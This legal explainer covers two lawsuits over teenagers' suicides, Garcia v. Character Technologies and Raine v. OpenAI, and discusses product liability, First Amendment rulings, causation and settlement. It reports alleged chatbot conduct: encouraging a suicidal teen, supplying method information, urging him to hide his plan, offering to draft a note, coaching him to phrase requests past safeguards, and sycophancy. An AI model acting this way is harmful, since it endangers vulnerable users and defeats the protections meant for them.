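# Raine v. OpenAI and Garcia v. Character Technologies: two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and chatbot liability

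## The two deaths, the two chatbots and the claims in each suit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) and *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) are American lawsuits in which parents seek to hold a chatbot company liable for the suicide of a teenage son. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando, Florida, in October 2024 over the death of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-play app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California state court in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of Adam Raine, aged 16. A judge let most of Garcia's case go forward in May 2025, and the parties later settled. The Raines' case is still pending, and OpenAI denies responsibility. Since the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*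 (2026), it has been one of twelve suits managed together. The accounts of the two deaths below are the parents' allegations, not findings of a court.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people exchange messages with "characters", which include invented people, celebrities, and figures from film and fiction. Users can also make their own by typing a name and a description, though Garcia alleges that the company's programming and training data shape the replies more than those inputs do. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the May 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes her account of how the app works. An ellipsis appears before a reply arrives, as if someone were typing. The replies contain "Uhm" and "Heh", and many characters insist that they are real people when a user asks. Until August 2024, the app was rated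 for ages twelve and over.

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He tried characters that posed as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but he mostly talked with figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. Garcia alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the junior varsity basketball team and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and attributed his problems to social media. On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone.

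He found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character replied, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He fatally injured himself moments later and died about an hour after that, on 28 February 2024 (the order misprints the year as 2025). Garcia relies on this last conversation, along with his decline over the preceding months, to show that the app caused his death. The character's messages do not mention death, so Garcia's argument depends on reading them alongside everything Sewell had already written.

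### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. In October he asked about the driving rules for teenagers. His version ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. In late autumn he told the chatbot that he felt nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and in December that the thought of suicide calmed him.

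His parents allege that ChatGPT responded to these messages with sympathy and more questions, that it supplied information about methods from January 2025, and that it continued in March after he uploaded photographs of injuries from attempts. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT asked him to keep it out of sight. Five days before his death, he said he did not want his parents to blame themselves, and ChatGPT answered that this did not mean he owed them survival and offered to help with a note. He died on 11 April 2025, a few hours after a final conversation. The Raines say that ChatGPT commented on his preparations in that conversation and suggested improvements.

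The Raines rely heavily on how often suicide and self-harm came up in Adam's chats. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and according to the Raines no safeguard ever ended a conversation or alerted them. They concede in the original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources". The law firm Tyson & Mendes says in its explainer that ChatGPT never recommended help, which goes further than the parents' own claim on a point central to OpenAI's defence.

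A role-play app's appeal is the illusion of talking to a person, and Garcia alleges that Character Technologies offered that illusion to children and let it turn sexual. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a general-purpose assistant. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* lists schoolwork, recipes, coding and "therapeutic" conversation among its uses, and presents the Raines' suit as the first over harm from a chatbot of this kind. (The Center advised the Raines' lawyers.) The Raines therefore have to explain how a homework tool became a confidant. They blame four features: a memory that stores personal details across conversations, human-like expressions of empathy, constant availability, and sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

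### The law behind the claims

Each suit began with a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff states the facts and the legal claims. A defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. The equivalent in California's state courts is called a demurrer. A plaintiff who gets past this stage can gather evidence but has not yet proved anything.

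Both complaints centre on strict product liability, the rule that a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product rather than a mistake in making one copy of it. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The Raines say GPT-4o is defective under both tests. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. These claims all presuppose that a chatbot is a "product", and Tyson & Mendes note that courts have hesitated to extend strict liability to stand-alone software and to information.

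Plaintiffs who fear losing that argument also plead negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. Negligence per se lets a plaintiff prove that failure by showing that the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like the victim. Garcia based this claim on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors.

A family can bring two kinds of claim over a death. In a wrongful death claim, the family seeks compensation for its own losses, such as companionship and funeral costs. In a survival claim, it brings the case the dead person could have brought if alive, such as one for suffering before death. Both claims require proof of causation, which is particularly difficult in cases of suicide because courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death.

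Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Garcia tried to preempt that defence by pleading that Character.AI is itself an "information content provider", meaning that its chatbot's messages are the company's own content. She also sought to hold Google liable as a component part manufacturer, a company that makes only part of a product but can be liable for harm the finished product causes.

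An appeals court's decision binds the courts below it. A federal trial judge's decision binds only the parties to the case, though other judges may follow it if they find it persuasive. The Florida court held that Character.AI's app is a product where the alleged defect lies in its design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. The Raines can therefore cite that ruling in San Francisco, but a California judge does not have to follow it.

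### The claims side by side

The table follows Garcia's original complaint and the Raines' amended one of October 2025, the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*.

| | *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* | *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court, Middle District of Florida, Orlando | Superior Court of California, San Francisco |
| Defendants | Character Technologies; founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google and its parent Alphabet; 50 unnamed defendants | Three OpenAI entities; Sam Altman; up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors |
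| Causes of action | Strict liability and negligence, each for design and for failure to warn; negligence per se; intentional infliction of emotional distress; wrongful death; survival; unjust enrichment; Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; loss of consortium (a parent's loss of a child's company) | Strict liability and negligence, each for design and for failure to warn; California's Unfair Competition Law; wrongful death; survival |
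| Alleged defects | Characters that pass for human; sexual content within reach of minors; characters posing as therapists; no adequate warnings | Features that foster dependence; conflicting safety rules; no automatic end to conversations about self-harm; no adequate warnings |
| Remedies sought | Damages, including punitive damages; filters; warnings that the app is unsuitable for minors; limits on the use of minors' data; deletion of models built on improperly obtained data | Damages, including punitive damages; refund of subscription fees; age checks; parental consent and alerts; fixed refusals on suicide methods; quarterly independent audits |

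Garcia's list of claims is longer because she alleged sexual exploitation and the taking of a child's data as well as a death. The unjust enrichment claim covered the data. She alleged that Character Technologies trained its model on Sewell's most intimate messages and should not keep the benefit. To show that the design was at fault, her side also ran tests of about two hours on the app. In one, a tester created a character with the written instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual, but after a few exchanges the character "kissed" the tester. A handful of chats run by a party to the case is weak as an experiment, but it bears on whether the company or the user who writes a character is responsible for what the character does.

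The Raines kept closer to ordinary product law and made their statutory arguments under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. They cite the California statute that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and the rules against practising psychology without a licence. Garcia used breach of a statute to support a claim for damages, through negligence per se, while the Raines ask only for a refund and court orders to change the product under the Unfair Competition Law.

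### Google on one side, Altman on the other

Garcia also sued Google. Shazeer and De Freitas had built chatbot technology there, which Google declined to release on safety grounds, and they left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies. Google supplied the startup with cloud computing from May 2023. In August 2024, in a $2.7 billion deal, it licensed the startup's model and rehired both men. The obvious weakness in the claim is that Sewell had died just over five months before that deal. Garcia's lawyers replied, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, that Google had been "instrumental" in the design from the beginning and that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services does not amount to aiding a wrong. Garcia amended her complaint in November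 2024 and again after the May 2025 ruling. According to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025), the later version added detail on Google's role.

The Raines also sued Altman and unnamed employees and investors over their roles in the launch of GPT-4o. An executive is not liable for a company's wrongs merely because of his position, so the Raines make claims about what Altman did himself. They allege that he learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and moved the launch forward to 13 May. They say this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. The unnamed employees are accused of helping to cut the tests short, and the investors of pressing for speed. The Raines would have to get their names from OpenAI's records, through the exchange of evidence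 before trial.

### The lawyers the two cases shared

The complaints are similar because the Tech Justice Law Project worked on both. It brought Garcia's suit with the Social Media Victims Law Center, and both organisations use product liability against technology companies. In a November 2025 memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California, they said that the Tech Justice Law Project began preparing a case against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and that the case "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". The Tech Justice Law Project then partnered with Edelson PC, a Chicago and San Francisco firm, and the two filed the Raines' complaint on 26 August 2025.

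By the time of the memorandum, the Tech Justice Law Project had left the case, for reasons the memorandum does not give, and Edelson PC now represents the Raines alone. The lawyers who filed it had an interest in stressing what the cases have in common, since they were asking the court to group the Raines' suit with seven of their own, over the Raines' objection. But the original complaints do make similar claims. Each alleges that the chatbot's human-like design was the defect, that the company knew of the danger and launched anyway, and that the death was the predictable result.

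### What the amended Raine complaint added

The original complaint mainly accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's launch. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. The Raines attribute this conflict to the rushed launch. They also criticise the testing. OpenAI appears to have tested GPT-4o on one harmful question at a time, and by that method the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns, which is how people use it, the figure fell to 73.5%.

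On 22 October 2025 the Raines filed an amended complaint with the same seven causes of action and a new explanation of why ChatGPT continued the conversations. They allege that from July 2022 OpenAI's guidelines listed self-harm among the topics that called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the first Model Spec replaced this with an instruction to give users space to feel heard. The assistant was to encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". A revision of 12 February 2025 left suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and moved them to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations". His parents say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

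The documents are OpenAI's own, so they are stronger evidence than reports of a hurried launch, but their interpretation is open to dispute. The 2022 guideline prohibited content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and it is not obvious that this covers a teenager describing his own despair. The February 2025 text still said that the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. Altman has described the Model Spec as a statement of how OpenAI intends its models to behave, so evidence is still needed to show how closely GPT-4o followed it. The timing does not settle much either, because Adam's crisis was deepening in the same weeks. The amended complaint also contradicts itself by keeping an older passage alleging that the Model Spec required refusal, a few pages before a new passage alleging that it removed that requirement.

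Even so, the change moves the case from carelessness towards intent, in a limited sense. The Raines allege that OpenAI removed a protection on purpose, to keep users engaged, knowing what might follow. They do not allege that anyone at the company wanted Adam to die, and unlike Garcia they plead no intentional tort. In California punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, and a conscious disregard for the safety of others can count as malice. The original complaint already made that claim, and the amendment supports it with dated decisions by OpenAI. The amendment also gives the Raines an answer to the explanation OpenAI published on the day they sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". They now call that explanation a distraction from the rule that OpenAI removed.

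## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the May 2025 ruling and the settlement

Character Technologies, its two founders and Google asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss Garcia's case before either side had gathered evidence. Judge Anne Conway heard argument on 28 April 2025, and her ruling appeared on 21 May. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's 49-page *Order* (2025) dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, against Google as well as Character Technologies. Garcia had voluntarily dropped Google's parent, Alphabet. The founders had argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway left that question for later, and Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows the two sides still arguing over it in December.

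### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants' broadest argument, which would have ended the case if accepted, relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment limits government power over speech, including courts' power to award damages for it. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's messages are speech, that its users have a right to receive them, and that all of Garcia's claims therefore fail.

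Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights, but Conway disagreed. Courts usually require people to argue from their own rights, but they have long allowed sellers to assert the rights of their customers. She cited Supreme Court cases about a vendor who challenged a ban on selling beer to young men and a lecturer who had given contraceptives to an unmarried student. She thought Character Technologies had a similar relationship with its users.

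The company still had to show that the output is speech, and here Conway found its argument thin. It compared chatting with a character to talking with a computer-controlled figure in a video game, or with other people on social media, since the Supreme Court has protected both media. For Conway, what mattered was *how* the chatbot resembles them. Video games won protection because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue, characters and music, and social media platforms because choosing and arranging other people's posts is itself expressive. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind both Character.AI and ChatGPT.)

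Garcia's more ambitious theory was that output is not speech unless a human meant to communicate something by it. According to the National Constitution Center, she relied on a 1983 appeals decision about Blackie, a talking cat, whom the judges did not consider a person with free-speech rights. The company called that precedent misplaced. Conway cited it in a footnote to support the point that a chatbot is not a "person" either, but she did not fully adopt Garcia's theory. She accepted that the intent test comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, rather than words. But because courts use that test to identify conduct that resembles speech, she inferred that speech itself must be expressive.

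To decide whether a language model's output is expressive, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how platforms moderate content. Barrett suggested that an algorithm written to remove posts with a particular message carries out a human choice. She was less sure about a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model determine what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and she was "not prepared" to treat it as speech "at this stage".

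The ruling meant only that the defendants could not use the First Amendment to end the case in May 2025. Conway did not hold that the output is *not* speech. The companies could have raised the argument again, with evidence, at summary judgment, the later stage at which a judge decides whether any issues need a trial. She also did not decide what would follow if the output were speech, and some kinds of speech, such as incitement and defamation, get little or no protection.

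Much of the coverage claimed more than Conway had decided. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* said that free speech protections "cannot apply to a chatbot". Garcia's own lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project summarised the ruling in much the same way. They also wrote that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, a question Conway had expressly left open. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately called the First Amendment ruling a "punt".

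### The argument over the speech ruling

Critics objected even to Conway's decision to leave open whether chatbot output is speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever tool is used. The law professor Eric Goldman was blunter in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that stringing words together is what speech means and that the only sensible question is who the speaker is. He also pointed out that Barrett's remarks are not binding law, and that Conway passed over *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois decision that rejected claims about the allegedly addictive game Roblox for several First Amendment reasons. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the think tank AEI, took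 a similar position.

Goldman thinks the defendants are partly to blame for this. They relied on their users' right to receive messages, which let them avoid claiming that they publish those messages. That is useful to a company that may one day face a defamation suit, but it left the case without a clear speaker. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, describes the odd result that the company could assert a right to receive speech even though the court was not yet willing to call the messages speech.

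The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its makers and users, and warned that without any protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That danger is real, but a court could strike down such a ban and still let a parent sue over a badly designed app. Verfassungsblog (2025) leaves room for a similar distinction, suggesting that the First Amendment may cover AI output, though not necessarily all of it. Courts are still working out the question. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts Conway's scepticism with a Georgia state court ruling that was more open to treating chatbot output as expressive.

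Goldman is right that "words strung together" is an awkward place to draw a line. But Conway's underlying question still seems fair, because the answer depends on facts nobody had yet produced, above all how much the people at Character Technologies decided what its characters would say. The more the company showed that the messages reflected its own choices, the stronger its free speech claim would have been, but the easier it would have been for Garcia to hold it responsible for them.

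AEI argued in a later piece that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

### The app and the ideas in it

Strict liability in Florida applies only to a "product", and the defendants said that Character.AI is a service. The legal text that Florida follows gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but does not define the term, so judges look at the purpose of the rule and at what other courts have done. Conway began with a point in the defendants' favour, that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. They have refused to do so even when a plaintiff alleged that a video game had inspired a killing.

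Conway then relied on a Florida trial court's decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit someone, and the victim alleged that the app was defective because it distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed. Conway sorted Garcia's allegations the same way. The allegations about content concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Those about design concerned the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report a problem, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to screen out indecent material. The conversations may have harmed Sewell, she wrote, but they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She concluded that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather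 than ideas or expressions within the app".

The cases the judge relied on for this point carry limited weight. The Lyft decision came from a state trial court, and another case she cited, about the dating app Grindr, was a recommendation that was never adopted because the parties agreed to end the case. She acknowledged that courts have split over whether social media platforms are products.

Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He would confine product liability to physical goods. He also argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. His objection is strongest against the allegation most central to Garcia's case, the characters' human mannerisms. Conway listed these as design, but a character that types "Uhm" or insists it is a real person is doing so in words. The distinction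 holds up better for the missing age check and reporting button, which a lawyer could describe to a jury without quoting any messages. Goldman objects to age checks on a different ground, that the First Amendment forbids the government to require them.

*What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, a more sympathetic analysis, concludes the opposite, that existing law is flexible enough for courts to deal with harm from AI without new doctrines.

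### What became of the other claims

Negligence requires a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In Florida the usual exception is for those who take someone into custody, as a hospital does. Garcia admitted that nobody at Character Technologies had custody of Sewell, and Conway found no legal authority for Garcia's suggestion that control over the app was enough. Conway instead found a duty under a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" to take precautions if they are in a position to control that risk. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew of the dangers before they released the app. The finding of a duty may matter as much to other bereaved families as the product ruling, since it does not depend on a special relationship with the person who died.

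Some of the remaining claims survived with little support. Negligence per se rested on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity live online where a child under 16 can see it. Whether a typed kiss counts is a hard question, but Conway noted that both sides had offered only conclusory statements about it and let the claim proceed. Goldman complains that she passed quickly over several other difficulties. Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers was enough for the failure-to-warn claim; she did not have to show a habit of reading warnings. The deceptive-practices claim went ahead because she alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real people, though Conway observed that she never specifically alleged that he took the "therapist" for a licensed one.

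The unjust enrichment claim, over Sewell's subscription fees and data, also survived. The defendants argued that he had received use of the app in return, but Conway was not ready to find that exchange adequate. Goldman objected that courts don't normally ask whether a bargain was adequate, and that almost every business keeps its users' data and uses it to improve what it sells. He doubted that this part of the ruling would last.

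Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, without leave to amend. Florida reserves that claim for outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and all the conduct here took place online. Even if the conduct was outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present to see it.

### Google's part

Garcia had two theories against Google. Under the first, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway worked through the second version:

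- **A component.** Garcia's allegation that the underlying model began at Google would not be enough if it meant only that Character Technologies used technology like LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model whose technology Google had made public. But she also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of the app itself.
- **A substantial part in the integration.** Google supplied the cloud computing and specialised chips without which, on Garcia's account, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway contrasted this with a case about a company that had merely designed car seats together with the carmaker.
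- **Defect and harm.** The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its messages.

The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires an underlying wrong, substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the wrong, not just that Google should have known. To show knowledge, Garcia cited Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models, including employees' warnings that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to what a model writes. On substantial assistance, Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided terrorists merely by offering them the same service as everyone else. She reasoned that Google's computing services were available only to sophisticated customers and were tailored to Character Technologies.

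The judge recounts the $2.7 billion deal of August 2024 as background and does not use it in applying either test. An allegation that the deal left Character Technologies a "shell" comes up only in the dispute over the founders. Leaving the deal out of the tests helps Garcia, because Google's liability then rests on what it allegedly did before Sewell died.

Knowledge looks like the weakest part of the claim against Google. Its staff's opinions of LaMDA in 2021 are not the same as knowledge, two years later, that another company's app was defective. Goldman noted that either company might have fixed the problem in between, and that Google could not introduce evidence of a fix on a motion to dismiss. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress argued that *Taamneh* requires culpable, intentional participation and that providing general business services doesn't meet that standard.

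Goldman also worried that anyone who lets others build on a language model could become strictly liable for what those others build. The order does not go that far, since Conway excluded technology that Google had merely made public. But she counted supplying computing power as taking part in the integration, and many AI startups rent computing power from a large company that also makes models.

### The attempt to appeal

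A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable point of law if that might end the case sooner. The companies asked for an early appeal on the speech question and on aiding and abetting. FIRE told the court that the speech issue would decide the lawsuit, and added on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the ruling might otherwise go unreviewed for years. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a policy group, also supported an immediate appeal.

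Conway refused to consider these outside briefs, rejecting four of them as unhelpful (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025). Garcia's lawyers conceded that the speech questions might be important but said that answering them would do little to advance the case (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025).

On 15 July 2025 Conway denied the request. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations rather than a pure question of law. Her first reason directly contradicts FIRE's position, since she evidently did not think that calling the output speech would be enough to end the lawsuit.

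### The settlement of January 2026

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google before the case reached summary judgment. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. One of the suits against the companies concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Nearly a week later, the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, told Legal Newsline that the agreement covered all the claims it had brought over Character.AI.

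Fortune (2026) reported a "settlement in principle" with undisclosed details, and said the filings contained no admission of liability. A legal news report quoted in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), a lawyer's survey of chatbot litigation, adds that the companies committed to new safety features for users under 18. The agreement itself is not public, so outsiders cannot tell from it how strong either side thought its case was.

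Conway dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ran out in early April. It is unclear whether Garcia and the companies signed final terms. In a joint status report of 15 April in *Montoya*, the related Colorado case, the parties described an agreement in principle and a request to pause the case while they finalised it. Rinkerman, writing in June, treats Garcia's case as settled.

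### The ruling in later cases

Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nevertheless presents the order's ruling on product status as extending to AI chatbots the design-focused reasoning that a federal court in California had applied to social media.

Google has continued to contest that reasoning, now over its own chatbot. In May 2026 it asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In a suit over a Gemini user's suicide, the plaintiffs went further than Conway had, arguing that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide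 behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

Defamation plaintiffs have to argue nearly the opposite, that a chatbot's output conveys statements of fact for which a company can be held responsible. In July 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that the activist Robby Starbuck could pursue Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot had allegedly made against him, according to Claims Journal (2026).
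Treating output as statements of fact makes it harder to argue that a chatbot's words communicate nothing, though it doesn't contradict Conway, since defamatory speech can lead to liability anyway.

Plaintiffs in Florida have since applied these arguments to violence against other people. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. Her claims include negligence and strict liability for design and failure to warn. In June the state's attorney general filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, with strict liability among its ten counts.

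In a suit over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing the company argues that the First Amendment does not protect it. Plaintiffs in Florida can answer OpenAI's argument about duty by citing Conway's order, in which she asked whether releasing the app created a foreseeable risk to people in general and did not require Garcia to show that Character Technologies knew what Sewell in particular would do.

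## Raine v. OpenAI: the company's defence and the coordinated California cases

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025, about a month after they amended their complaint. An answer denies the allegations and lists defences, whereas Character Technologies had asked the Florida court for an early ruling on the law. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a short Particle.news summary, describes a general denial and defences including lack of causation, misuse, comparative fault (dividing responsibility among everyone to blame) and Section 230. After a general denial, the Raines have to prove everything they allege, including that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, while OpenAI has to prove misuse and the fault of others.

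### Causation and Adam's earlier history

OpenAI's main defence is that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as Claims Journal (2025) quotes the filing. The company relies on Adam's own messages, in which he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts, among other risk factors, for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says that he looked for information about suicide elsewhere. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company adds that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

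The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". The two sides also disagree about whether the complaint quotes the chats fairly. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used "selective portions" that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. According to an update on the same page, the Raines had chosen by 17 December to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. That choice makes it less likely that they were trying to hide context, though the court still had to decide what to make public.

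Adam's history does not defeat the claim by itself. Under California law, a defendant's conduct can be a substantial factor in the harm without being the only one, and a company that makes a vulnerable person worse can't escape liability by pointing to the vulnerability. But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A jury would therefore have to decide what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had refused to go on, or if someone had received an alert. The Raines' best evidence is probably the exchange in which Adam wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and ChatGPT asked him to keep it out of sight. His use of other sources weakens the allegation about information on methods much more than it weakens the allegation about this exchange.

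The Raines also face the old rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation. The rule has an exception for hospitals and others with custody of the person, and a California appeals court recognised two more in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence left the victim unable to control the suicidal impulse, but not if the victim understood the act and could have refrained.

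The Raines plead no intentional tort, so the first of the *Tate* exceptions fits their case badly. The second is also a poor fit, because Adam's conversations went on for months and included planning, which OpenAI can present as deliberation. The family can argue better from the more general rule that a later act does not break the chain of causation when it is the danger that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Under that rule, if GPT-4o was defective because it could draw a suicidal teenager further towards suicide, Adam's suicide would not break the chain.

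OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court refused to hold church counsellors liable for the suicide of a young man they had advised. The court said that foreseeing the danger did not by itself create a duty to prevent it. That rule is less favourable to plaintiffs than the Florida rule Judge Conway applied in Garcia's case. The Raines can distinguish *Nally* because they accuse OpenAI of making the danger worse, while the complaint against the counsellors was mainly that they had failed to get the man psychiatric help. Much may therefore depend on whether a judge focuses on what ChatGPT did or on what OpenAI failed to do.

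### Misuse, the terms of use and shared fault

OpenAI also says that Adam broke its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm. The terms also forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The company also cites an FAQ page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it. That argument looks weak, because a warning about factual errors doesn't tell users that a chatbot may be dangerous to a suicidal child.

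Edelson found it amazing that OpenAI would blame Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The original *Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT told Adam how to present his requests so that it could answer them. If the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that he outwitted the safeguards.

In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Carmakers, for example, must plan for crashes even though cars are not meant to be crashed. OpenAI's Model Spec contained instructions for conversations with users who mention suicide, so the company expected such conversations. It would have to argue that Adam's way of getting past the safeguards was extraordinary, which is difficult for a developer that tests its models against such attempts.

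The terms of use are not much stronger as a contract, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and lets a minor's heirs do so if the minor dies. The terms may still matter as evidence that Adam knew he was ignoring a rule, which bears on comparative fault.

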